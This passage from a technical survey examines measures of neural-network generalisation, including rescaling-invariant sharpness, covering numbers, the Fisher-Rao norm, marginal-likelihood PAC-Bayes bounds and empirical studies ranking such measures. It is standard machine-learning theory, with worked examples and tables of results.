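whose trace is 2 at $c=1$ and about 10,000 at $c=100$. In general, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalents that are as sharp as we like. In deeper networks, a single rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting sharp directions does not solve the problem. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss fails for the opposite reason. For networks with one hidden layer and non-zero weight matrices, Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum.

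As with norms, one can take the smallest value over rescalings. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, minimise the trace of the Hessian over all layer-wise rescalings. If $\mathrm{Tr}\,H_l$ is the part of the trace that belongs to layer $l$, multiplying that layer by $\alpha_l$ divides this part by $\alpha_l^2$. The product of the $\alpha_l$ must be 1, so the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives, for $L$ layers without biases,

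$$\min_\alpha\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,H_l}{\alpha_l^2}=L\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\mathrm{Tr}\,H_l\Big)^{1/L}.$$

In the example with one point, the minimum sharpness equals 2 for every $c$. But like the product of Frobenius norms, it can change if we rescale one unit of a layer and not the others. For the running example with training inputs $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both labelled 1, it is $\sqrt2\,(c+1/c)$, which rises from 2.8 at $c=1$ to 141 at $c=100$.

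Kim and colleagues' connectivity sharpness, which is based on the same relative changes as their bound, also avoids this. It multiplies the derivative of each output with respect to each weight by that weight, squares the product, and sums over weights, outputs and training examples. On the same two examples it is 4 for every $c$, because the factor in each weight cancels the factor in its derivative.

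Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight vectors connected by a chosen group of symmetries as a single point, and defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space. For squared loss and a network that fits every training example exactly, Miyagawa proves that this trace is at most $2B/\eta$ if SGD with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ is stable at that solution. Stable here means that a linearised SGD step does not increase the average squared distance from the solution.

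However, the quotient flatness depends on how we measure distances in the new space, and removing the symmetries does not determine this choice. In the network with one hidden unit and $w_1>0$, the product $p=w_1w_2$ identifies the function. At $p=3$, with the single input $x=1$, the quotient flatness is 1 if we measure changes in $p$ and 9 if we measure changes in $\ln p$.

Like the path norm, connectivity sharpness still depends on redundant units. Adding the cancelling pair $M\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)-M\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ to the running example raises the connectivity sharpness on the two training examples from 4 to $4+4M^2$, which is 40,004 when $M=100$. Because weights can be equivalent without being rescalings of each other, Cheng and colleagues regard scale invariance as desirable but do not require it of the measures they study.

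## Measures defined on the function instead of the weights

The path norm and connectivity sharpness are unchanged by rescaling that preserves the network's function, but they can still differ between other weight settings that compute the same function. A measure $m(f)$ computed only from the input-output function $f$ avoids this problem, because $f_w=f_{w'}$ implies $m(f_w)=m(f_{w'})$, whatever makes the two functions equal.

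Other measures of this kind are easier to compute than the smallest equivalent norm but give less information about the trained network. Some have the same value for every network with a given architecture, and others have the same value for every network that fits a given training set.

### Covering numbers

The definition of the covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\epsilon)$ of a class of functions $\mathcal F$ does not involve weights. It is the smallest number of functions in $\mathcal F$ such that every function in $\mathcal F$ is within distance $\epsilon$ of at least one of them. The distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs on a bounded set of inputs.

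Covering numbers turn an infinite class into a finite list. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz. If $f$ is within $\epsilon$ of $g$, their training losses differ by at most $\epsilon$, and so do their expected losses. Applying the bound for a finite list of candidates to the functions in the cover therefore shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

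$$\mathcal E(f)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f)\ \le\ 2\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\epsilon)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The usual way to build a cover is to lay a grid over the weights, which counts equivalent networks separately. Take $f(x)=v\,\mathrm{relu}(ax)$ with both weights and the input between $-1$ and 1. To get every output right to within 0.01, the grid has to come within 0.005 of each weight, which takes 200 values per weight, or 40,000 networks. But for positive $a$ the function equals $av\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, so it depends only on the product $av$, and 100 functions cover all values of that product. Another 100 cover the functions with negative $a$, so about 200 are enough in total. Halving the allowed error $\epsilon$ doubles this number but quadruples the number of networks in the grid.

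Deng and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks with one output and all weights and biases between $-B$ and $B$, where $B\ge1$. Let $S$ be the number of parameters, $H$ the number of hidden units (or channels) that we can rescale freely, and $G$ the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers. Then

$$\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\epsilon)\ \le\ \frac{C}{G}\,\epsilon^{-(S-H)}\qquad\text{for }0<\epsilon\le2B,$$

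where $C$ depends on the architecture, on $B$ and on the range of the inputs, but not on $\epsilon$. A plain grid gives the exponent $S$.

To lower the exponent, we rescale the hidden units layer by layer, starting with the first. We multiply each unit's incoming weights and bias by the factor that brings the largest of them to $B$ in absolute value, and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. The factor is at least 1, so the outgoing weights stay within the limits. Every function in the class therefore has parameters in which each hidden unit has an incoming weight or bias equal to $B$ or $-B$, which leaves only $S-H$ numbers to choose. Reordering the units maps the remaining grid to itself, so we can keep one network from each set of reorderings, which gives the divisor $G$.

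Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\epsilon^{-(S-H)}$ for every architecture with at least two units in each hidden layer, so the exponent cannot be lowered any further. This fits their earlier result that rescaling and permutation are the only quasianalytic symmetries. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that the lower bound also includes the factor $1/G$. To show this for deeper networks, they need to assume that almost all non-degenerate parameters are identifiable up to rescaling and permutation. It is an open question which deep architectures satisfy this assumption.

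In a wide network the saving is tiny. A classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has

$$S=784\cdot100+100+100\cdot10+10=79{,}510$$

parameters and $H=100$, so the exponent falls to 79,410, or by about 0.13%. With a single output, as in the theorem, $S$ is 78,601 and the reduction is again 0.13%. For that network, the explicit constant in the theorem gives $\ln\mathcal N\le1.659$ million at $\epsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$, if the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1. The same calculation without the symmetries gives 1.661 million. With 50,000 training examples, the square root in the generalisation bound is 4.07 in one case and 4.08 in the other, so the bound is vacuous either way.

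The symmetries barely change the generalisation bound, even though permutations divide the covering number by $100!\approx9\times10^{157}$ and the lower exponent divides it by another $10^{200}$ before we count the constant. The bound contains only the logarithm of the covering number, and each of the 79,510 parameters contributes a similar amount to that logarithm.

The saving is larger if units have few incoming weights. In a network with one wide hidden layer and $d$ inputs, $H/S$ is about $1/(d+2)$, which is a third for a single input. The saving also depends on positive homogeneity. For activations with several kinks, such as one that clips its input to $[-1, 1]$, the upper bound of Deng and colleagues keeps the exponent $S$. They also computed the rank of the matrix of derivatives for a network with 45 parameters and 8 hidden units. The rank was 37 with ReLU, but 45 with the clipping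 activation when the inputs to the units crossed both kinks.

The number $S-H$ also helps determine how much data a network needs. Suppose the labels are the outputs of an unknown network in the class plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Deng and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, no estimator can achieve a worst-case mean squared error below about $s^2(S-H)/n$, and that least squares comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. The $H$ redundant directions therefore require no extra data, but they make up only 0.13% of the parameters in the network above.

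Rescaling therefore affects a parameter count much less than it affects a norm. In the classifier with one output, it makes only one of the 786 parameters attached to each hidden unit redundant, but it can increase the norm without limit without changing the function.

However, a covering number describes a whole class of functions, so it is the same for a network that learned the true labels and one of the same architecture that memorised random labels. This was also the original objection to counting parameters.

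### The Fisher-Rao norm

A measure that distinguishes between trained networks has to depend on the particular function. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, proposed one that starts from the weights but turns out to depend only on the outputs. For a loss $\ell$, they define

$$\lVert w\rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=w^\top I(w)\,w,\qquad I(w)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_w\ell(f_w(x),y)\,\nabla_w\ell(f_w(x),y)^\top\big],$$

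where the average runs over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label, and the labels come from the network's own predictions, $I(w)$ is the Fisher information matrix of statistics. Multiplying out gives

$$\lVert w\rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=\mathbb E\big[\big(w\cdot\nabla_w\ell(f_w(x),y)\big)^2\big].$$

The quantity in the inner brackets is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage.

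For a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, this rate depends only on the outputs. Multiplying every weight by $1+t$ multiplies the output by $(1+t)^L$, because each layer contributes one factor. Differentiating at $t=0$ gives

$$w\cdot\nabla_wf_w(x)=L\,f_w(x),$$

and the chain rule then turns the definition into

$$\lVert w\rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}^2=L^2\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big\langle\frac{\partial\ell(f_w(x),y)}{\partial f_w(x)},\,f_w(x)\Big\rangle^2\Big].$$

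The right-hand side contains the function, the loss, the data and the number of layers, but no weights. Equivalent parameters of one architecture therefore have the same Fisher-Rao norm, even if they differ by cancelling units or by a hidden symmetry that nobody has described.

With the absolute loss $|f-y|$, the derivative is $\pm1$, so the norm is $L\sqrt{\mathbb E f(x)^2}$, which is $L$ times the typical size of the output. If the inputs of the running example are $(\pm1,\pm1)$ with equal probability, the outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the norm is $2\sqrt{1.5}\approx2.45$. The norm is the same for every $c$, and adding the pair with outgoing weights $M$ and $-M$ doesn't change it for any $M$.

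The identity does not hold for networks with biases. For example, a network can compute the constant function 1 with an output bias of 1, or with a hidden unit that has incoming weight 0, bias 1 and outgoing weight 1. Increasing all the parameters by 1% raises the output by 1% in the first case and by about 2% in the second, so with the absolute loss the two equivalent networks have norms of 1 and 2. Rescaling a unit still leaves the norm unchanged, even with biases. Liang and colleagues set all biases to zero and report that this made no significant difference to their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

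A measure that depends only on the function can still vary with something irrelevant to classification, such as the scale of the output. With two classes, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the output multiplied by the correct label, $1$ or $-1$. If every example has the same $m>0$, the norm is $L\,m/(1+e^m)$, which is $0.27L$ at $m=1$ and $0.00045L$ at $m=10$. If $m=1$, multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 therefore makes the norm about 590 times smaller without changing any classification. The same rescaling can shrink the norm of a network that has memorised random labels. Invariance to equivalent parameters does not prevent this, because the rescaling changes the function.

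### Where a capacity bound exists

Liang and colleagues proved a capacity bound in terms of the Fisher-Rao norm alone only for deep linear networks. Consider networks with one output and $\lVert w\rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}\le L\gamma$ under the absolute loss, which means $\mathbb Ef(x)^2\le\gamma^2$. A linear network computes $f(x)=u\cdot x$, where $u$ is the product of its matrices. Let $C=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, and assume that this matrix is invertible. The limit on the norm becomes $u^\top Cu\le\gamma^2$, and for given signs $\sigma_i$ the best match with the noise is

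$$\frac\gamma n\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,C^{-1/2}x_i\Big\rVert.$$

As in the calculation for a single linear predictor, the cross terms average to zero. Each remaining term has average squared length $\mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}C)=p$, the number of input coordinates. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Rad}\ \le\ \gamma\sqrt{\frac pn}.$$

With 784 inputs, 50,000 examples and $\gamma=1$, the bound is 0.125 for any width and depth. It is good for networks with many redundant weights, but it covers only linear functions.

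For ReLU networks, Liang and colleagues' bound has two parts. The first falls like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The second is the largest distance from a function within the Fisher-Rao limit to the nearest function in a smaller class, such as networks whose spectral norms have a bounded product. Liang and colleagues do not bound this distance.

In general, limiting the Fisher-Rao norm does not give a finite bound on Rademacher complexity. Suppose the inputs are single numbers drawn from a distribution with bounded density, plus a constant input that serves as a bias for the hidden units. Three ReLU units can produce a narrow spike of any height, so $3n$ hidden units can place a spike of height $K$ or $-K$ at each of $n$ training inputs. As the spikes get narrower, $\mathbb Ef(x)^2$ goes to zero, while the outputs on the training inputs remain $\pm K$ with any choice of signs. Networks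 with narrow enough spikes therefore satisfy any positive limit on the norm, however large $K$ is, so the class has infinite Rademacher complexity. Averaging over the training inputs instead of the distribution does limit the outputs there, but a network that can fit any labels then has a complexity of exactly $\gamma$, however many examples there are.

For the same reason, a smaller norm need not give a tighter guarantee. Liang and colleagues show that, for the absolute loss, the scaled Fisher-Rao norm $\lVert w\rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}/L$ is bounded above by the product of spectral norms, the group norm and the path norm, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. A limit on the Fisher-Rao norm therefore allows every function that a suitable limit on one of these other norms allows, and more. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise describes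 the Fisher-Rao norm as an upper bound on capacity in deep linear networks, but in ReLU networks only as a lower bound on the capacities that the other norms induce.

Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, later stated upper and lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with the cross-entropy loss. The bounds hold up to unspecified constants and depend on how many training examples a network classifies correctly and incorrectly. It is hard to see how they could limit the complexity of the class of all networks with a small norm, because these counts describe only one network in the class.

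### The probability that random weights fit the data

PAC-Bayes bounds allow another approach, because their two distributions can be over functions. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, consider binary classification. If the weights are drawn at random, for example as they are to initialise training, the resulting network has some probability $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ of classifying every training example correctly. Statisticians call this probability the marginal likelihood, and it does not depend on the trained weights.

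Suppose a network outputs $v\,\mathrm{relu}(ax)$ and predicts the positive class when the output is above 0, and the only training example is $x=1$ with a positive label. The network fits this example exactly when $a$ and $v$ are both positive, so independent Gaussian weights centred at zero give $p_{\mathrm{fit}}=1/4$. The weights $(a,v)=(1,1)$ and $(1000,\,0.001)$ compute the same function and lie in the same quadrant, so moving from one to the other does not change $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$.

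The prior $P$ is now the distribution of the functions that random weights produce. The posterior $Q$ is $P$ restricted to the functions that fit the training data, with probabilities divided by $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ so that they add up to 1. The ratio of posterior to prior is $1/p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ for each of these functions, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac1{p_{\mathrm{fit}}}.$$

If some labelling in the class is correct for all inputs, the theorem of Valle-Pérez and Louis states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, and at least $1-\delta'$ over a function $f$ drawn from $Q$,

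$$-\ln\big(1-\mathcal E(f)\big)\ <\ \frac{\ln(1/p_{\mathrm{fit}})+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\delta')}{n-1},$$

where $\mathcal E(f)$ is the probability of misclassifying a new example. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=\delta'=0.01$ and $p_{\mathrm{fit}}=e^{-1000}$, which is about $10^{-434}$, the error is below 9.7%.

Such tiny probabilities are informative because of how they build up. Add the training examples one at a time, and let $e_k$ be the probability that a random function which fits the first $k$ examples gets the next one wrong. Then

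$$\ln\frac1{p_{\mathrm{fit}}}=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}-\ln(1-e_k),$$

which is roughly the sum of the $e_k$ when they are small. The bound is therefore close to the average error made while learning. If the labels are coin flips, each next label has an average probability of one half, the sum is on average at least $n\ln2$, and the bound is typically no better than 50%, as it should be. If the error instead falls like $n^{-\alpha}$ with $0<\alpha<1$, averaging over the earlier, larger errors multiplies it by about $1/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha=1/2$, the bound is eventually about twice the true error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that under such a power law the bound falls at the same rate as the error, up to a constant.

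They also show that the divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them. This is the data processing inequality, which Rouchouse and colleagues applied to path products and signs. Mapping weights to functions also merges networks that have different path products but the same outputs, so it removes what cancelling units add to the divergence.

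### Replacing the network by a Gaussian process

A probability of $10^{-434}$ is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting those that fit, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate the network by its infinitely wide limit. The output of a wide random network is a sum of many small contributions from its hidden units, so by the central limit theorem its outputs on any fixed inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process, and its kernel gives the covariance of the outputs for each pair of inputs.

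The probability $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is then the probability that an $n$-dimensional Gaussian vector has signs that match the labels. For two examples whose outputs have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are positive is $\tfrac14+\arcsin(\rho)/(2\pi)$. At $\rho=0.9$ this is 0.43, while the probability that the first is positive and the second negative is 0.07. A training set therefore has a larger $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ and a tighter bound when similar inputs have the same label. The architecture determines which inputs count as similar.

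For thousands of examples there is no such formula, so Valle-Pérez and Louis use expectation propagation, an approximation method from Bayesian statistics. They can calculate the kernel exactly for fully connected networks, but for more complex architectures they estimate it from the outputs of many randomly initialised networks. The computation needed for the matrix calculations grows like $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and they put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples. They acknowledge that neither approximation has a guarantee on its error, so the computed numbers are estimates of a bound.

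### What the marginal likelihood cannot see

The theorem is about a function drawn from $Q$, whereas a trained network comes from an optimiser. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD found functions with roughly the probabilities that $Q$ assigns to them. The match need not be close, because the bound depends on $\delta'$ only through its logarithm. Suppose that, for every set of functions, an optimiser is at most $r$ times as likely as $Q$ to produce a function in that set. Then its chance of returning a function that violates the bound is at most $r\delta'$, and dividing $\delta'$ by $r$ to compensate adds $\ln r/(n-1)$ to the right-hand side. With 10,000 examples, even $r=e^{100}\approx10^{43}$ adds only 0.01. But nobody has proved such a limit for SGD, and an optimiser that always returned the same function could require a far larger $r$.

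$p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ depends only on the architecture, the distribution of random weights and the training set, so it has the same value for all optimisers, learning rates and training times. If two networks fit the same data but one generalises better, the bound does not distinguish them. *Position* calls this insensitivity both a strength and a limitation. The bound is unaffected by the drifting norms of normalised networks, but it also does not reflect any real effect of training on the function.

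Feature learning is the most important effect that the Gaussian process approximation misses. During training, hidden units can learn to respond to patterns that help with the task, and this changes which inputs the network treats as similar. The kernel of the Gaussian process comes from random hidden units, so it stays fixed whatever the labels are. Because the approximation assumes infinite width, it also cannot show whether the actual width affects generalisation. The theorem itself would allow for finite width if someone could compute $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ without the approximation.

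A measure can depend on the trained network through the probability of the function that the network computes. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, define $P(f)$ as the probability that random weights compute $f$. This is the volume of all the parameters that compute $f$, weighted by the density of the random weights. Different optimisers can find functions with different $P(f)$, but replacing a trained network with an equivalent one does not change $P(f)$.

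A short argument links this probability to the error. A function with error rate $e$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability $(1-e)^n\le e^{-en}$ (with Euler's number as the base on the right). If we allow each function a failure probability of $\delta P(f)$, these add up to at most $\delta$ over a countable class. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class that fits the training data satisfies

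$$\mathcal E(f)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Since $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions that fit, $P(f)$ is at most $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ for each of them. The logarithm in this bound is therefore at least as large as the one in the bound for $Q$.

When inputs vary continuously, the probability that random weights produce one exact function is usually zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore identify a function with its labels on a chosen set of training and test images. Adding test images can only lower $P(f)$, since random weights have more labels to match, so the value depends on the test set as well as on the network. In a small system with 128 possible inputs, Zhang and colleagues could estimate $P(f)$ directly from 100 million random networks, but only because a few of the $2^{128}$ possible functions are far more probable than the average one.

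## Do invariant measures predict generalisation better?

A measure that is invariant to rescaling is better behaved in theory, but it does not necessarily predict the performance of trained networks better. There are three separate tests, and a measure can pass one and fail the others. The first is whether a bound based on the measure gives a useful guarantee, which for losses between 0 and 1 requires the bound to be below 1. The second is whether the measure ranks networks correctly, so that networks with smaller values have smaller generalisation gaps. The third is whether the measure tracks the data, falling as the training set grows and rising as the task gets harder, at about the same rate as the test error.

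A bound can be vacuous in practice and still rank networks perfectly, as it would if it always equalled 1,000 times the true generalisation gap. A bound that always equals 0.9 is not vacuous, but it cannot rank networks because it is the same for all of them.

Invariance has helped produce useful guarantees in some cases but not others. Searching for the best rescaling roughly halved the PAC-Bayes bounds of Rouchouse and colleagues and brought some of them below 1. The path norm needs no such search, but it gave a bound of about $10^{29}$ for an 18-layer ResNet. Most experiments have instead tested how well measures rank networks by generalisation or track changes in it.

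### Random labels and wider networks

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on subsets of CIFAR-10 until the networks made no training errors. They trained some networks on the true labels and others on random ones. A good capacity measure should be larger for the networks trained on random labels, and should grow faster with the number of examples, because those networks have to memorise each label separately.

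They computed the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, and the path norms with $p=1$ and $p=2$, accounting for the margin in each case. All four measures were larger for random labels, and the gap grew with the training set. Invariance made no visible difference, since the gap grew most clearly for both the Frobenius product, which neuron-wise rescaling changes, and the path norm with $p=2$, which it does not change.

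A second experiment compared networks that all fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images. To make some of them generalise badly, the researchers added different numbers of randomly labelled images to the training set. The norms rose with the test error, but sharpness predicted it poorly.

The measures did worse when only the width changed. For the MNIST networks whose test error keeps falling as the hidden layer gets wider, the Frobenius product and the path norm with $p=1$ started rising beyond 128 units. The path norm with $p=2$ did better, but a valid capacity bound based on it also has to include the width, and with that factor it too failed to track the test error.

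### Ranking thousands of networks

Random labels are an extreme contrast, and a single setting such as width can affect both a measure and the test error even if the two are not directly linked. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to control for this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings of a convolutional network: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained all $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations on CIFAR-10 and stopped each run when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not reveal the generalisation gap. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

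Their basic score is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. However, a measure can score well by reflecting a single setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ordered networks by depth, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would have $\tau=0.362$. They therefore also compute $\tau$ among networks that differ in only one setting and average the results over the seven settings. On this controlled score, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

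| Measure | Unchanged by neuron-wise rescaling? | $\tau$ | Controlled score | Worst of the seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | yes | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | yes | 0.078 | 0.154 | −0.553 |
| Number of parameters | yes | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Euclidean norm of the weights | no | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 |
| Distance from initialisation | no | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 |
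| Spectral bound | no | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Sharpness, same limit for every weight | no | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 |
| Sharpness, limit proportional to each weight | nearly | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 |

The two sharpness measures depend on how far the weights can move, in the worst direction, before the training error exceeds 10%.

The spectral bound put only about 23% of pairs in the right order. Using zero instead of the initial weights as its reference matrices improved its rank correlation with the generalisation gap, but the correlation stayed negative. This was partly because of dropout, which usually reduces the gap but increased these norms. The bound was still informative in a sense, because reversing its ranking would predict the gap better, but a capacity measure is supposed to be small when the gap is small.

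The path norm ordered about 69% of pairs correctly, barely more than depth alone, but its controlled score is much higher. The Fisher-Rao norm did worse, although it is invariant to more than rescaling. It failed mainly on depth, probably in part because it contains the number of layers as a factor and deeper networks generalised better in this study. Over the other six settings, its average score is 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the path norm.

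*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that these methods can hide both failures and successes. It proposes evaluating measures by distributional robustness, that is, by how well a measure does under the least favourable conditions as well as on average. The last column of the table is a crude version of this test. Only the path norm and the proportional version of sharpness stay positive in every setting, and both are at least approximately invariant to rescaling. This favours invariance, but the number of parameters is also invariant and has the worst score in the column.

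### Norms that grow with the training set

These studies kept the size of the training set fixed or varied it only to contrast true and random labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined how bounds change as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of 1, until the networks classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

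With $n$ training examples, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. As a result, the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related PAC-Bayes bound grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls by a factor of about 3.3, while the bounds rise by a factor of about 6.6. Even a bound based on the parameter count does better, because it falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

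The growth persisted with a higher margin threshold, and the distance from initialisation also grew with squared loss. The distance between the weights learned from two different samples grew as well, so measuring from a better centre than the initial weights would not solve the problem. Larger batches made the bounds behave better.

Some of the growth in this experiment could come from imbalance between the units of a layer, which can change the product of spectral norms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* considers another possible cause, that the margins are unusual only near the training data, but finds no strong evidence for it. Nagarajan and Kolter blame the bounds' reliance on uniform convergence, which means limiting the gap for every function in a class at once. They construct an example in which no bound of this kind can succeed.

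### A limit that invariance does not remove

The example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The first part carries the label $y=\pm1$ through $x_1=2y\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part is pure Gaussian noise with squared length about 32, spread over many more dimensions than there are examples. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives

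$$w=\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,x_i.$$

The classifier is right when $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive. The table shows how the two parts of an input contribute to this number.

| Input | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On a training example, the noise contributes 32 because $w$ contains a copy of it. On a new example, the noise is nearly perpendicular to everything in $w$, so the classifier is almost always right. But if we replace $x_2$ with $-x_2$ in every training example, the classifier gets all of them wrong.

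Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction $\delta$ of all possible datasets, but these must be the same datasets for all functions. For $\delta\le1/4$, they are too few to include one dataset from nearly every pair of original and reversed data, so the bound must also cover a classifier trained on some dataset $S$ and evaluated on the reversal of $S$. Its error there is 1 and its expected error is close to 0, so the bound has to be close to 1, even though the classifier makes almost no errors on its own training data or on new data.

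The usual way to tighten a uniform bound is to consider fewer functions. Nagarajan and Kolter take this as far as possible by keeping only functions that the algorithm learns, all with expected error below some small $\epsilon$. Even then, the best uniform bound is at least $1-\epsilon$.

The linear Rademacher bound shows the same problem in terms of norms. The weight norm is $\lVert w\rVert\approx6\sqrt n$, the inputs have norm $R\approx\sqrt{32}$, and the training margin is $\theta\approx36$. The ratio $\lVert w\rVert R/(\theta\sqrt n)$ is about 0.94 for every $n$, because the norm grows as $\sqrt n$ and cancels the benefit of more data.

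Invariance to rescaling cannot help here, since a linear predictor has no equivalent weights to choose from. The argument also uses only the learned functions' predictions on different datasets. Choosing the smallest equivalent norm, switching to path products or computing a number directly from the function does not change which functions are learned, so the argument still applies. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to bounds that assign a separate value to each function, and to standard PAC-Bayes bounds.

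They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.5}$ as the number of training points $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. The moved points have the same distribution as the original ones, so the previous argument applies.

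Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies only to bounds that control the difference between expected and training loss in both directions, and they do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. The result also concerns guarantees rather than rankings, so a measure could still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise in a setting where no uniform bound is useful.

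### Similar test errors, very different path norms

The path norm did well in the study by Jiang and colleagues, and it does not change under neuron-wise rescaling. In *Position* (2026), Zhang and Louis therefore treat it as a strong candidate and test how small changes in training affect it. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate.

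| Optimiser and learning rate | Typical size of the path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near $10^5$ | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | near 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts at $10^5$ to $10^6$ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test errors barely differed. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the contrasts. (These values already include a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, which alone lowers them about 22-fold over this range.)

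The path norm also kept changing after the network had learned to classify every training image correctly. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose throughout training, from about 0.01 to 1. With SGD, it settled near 500 and then declined slowly. Label noise also gave contradictory results. As the researchers randomised more of the labels in a training set of 10,000 images, the path norm fell when SGD used a learning rate of 0.001 but rose when it used 0.1.

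Imbalance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights cannot explain these results, but other causes could. The paths may cancel to different degrees, the optimisers may find different functions, and the scale of the weights before normalisation layers may inflate the path norm. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam tends to increase the scale of the outputs after the network has fitted the data.

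They also consider a simpler case, linear regression with more weights than examples. Suppose training selects the solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, and we then measure its $\ell_r$ norm. As the training set grows, this norm levels off if $r>2(p-1)$ but not if $r<2(p-1)$. For example, with $p=1.8$, the $\ell_2$ norm levels off and the $\ell_1$ norm does not. How the measured norm changes with more data therefore depends on both $r$ and $p$. Since the predictors are linear, this dependence comes from the solution that training selects, and no correction for symmetry would remove it.

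Zhang and Louis compared many measures by taking pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and computing the typical factor by which each measure differed within a pair. They trained three architectures on each of two datasets, using seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds for each combination.

| Measure | Typical factor at similar test error |
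|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.23 |
| Sensitivity to noise proportional to each weight | 1.27 |
| Sensitivity to equal noise on every weight | 1.52 |
| Euclidean norm of the weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

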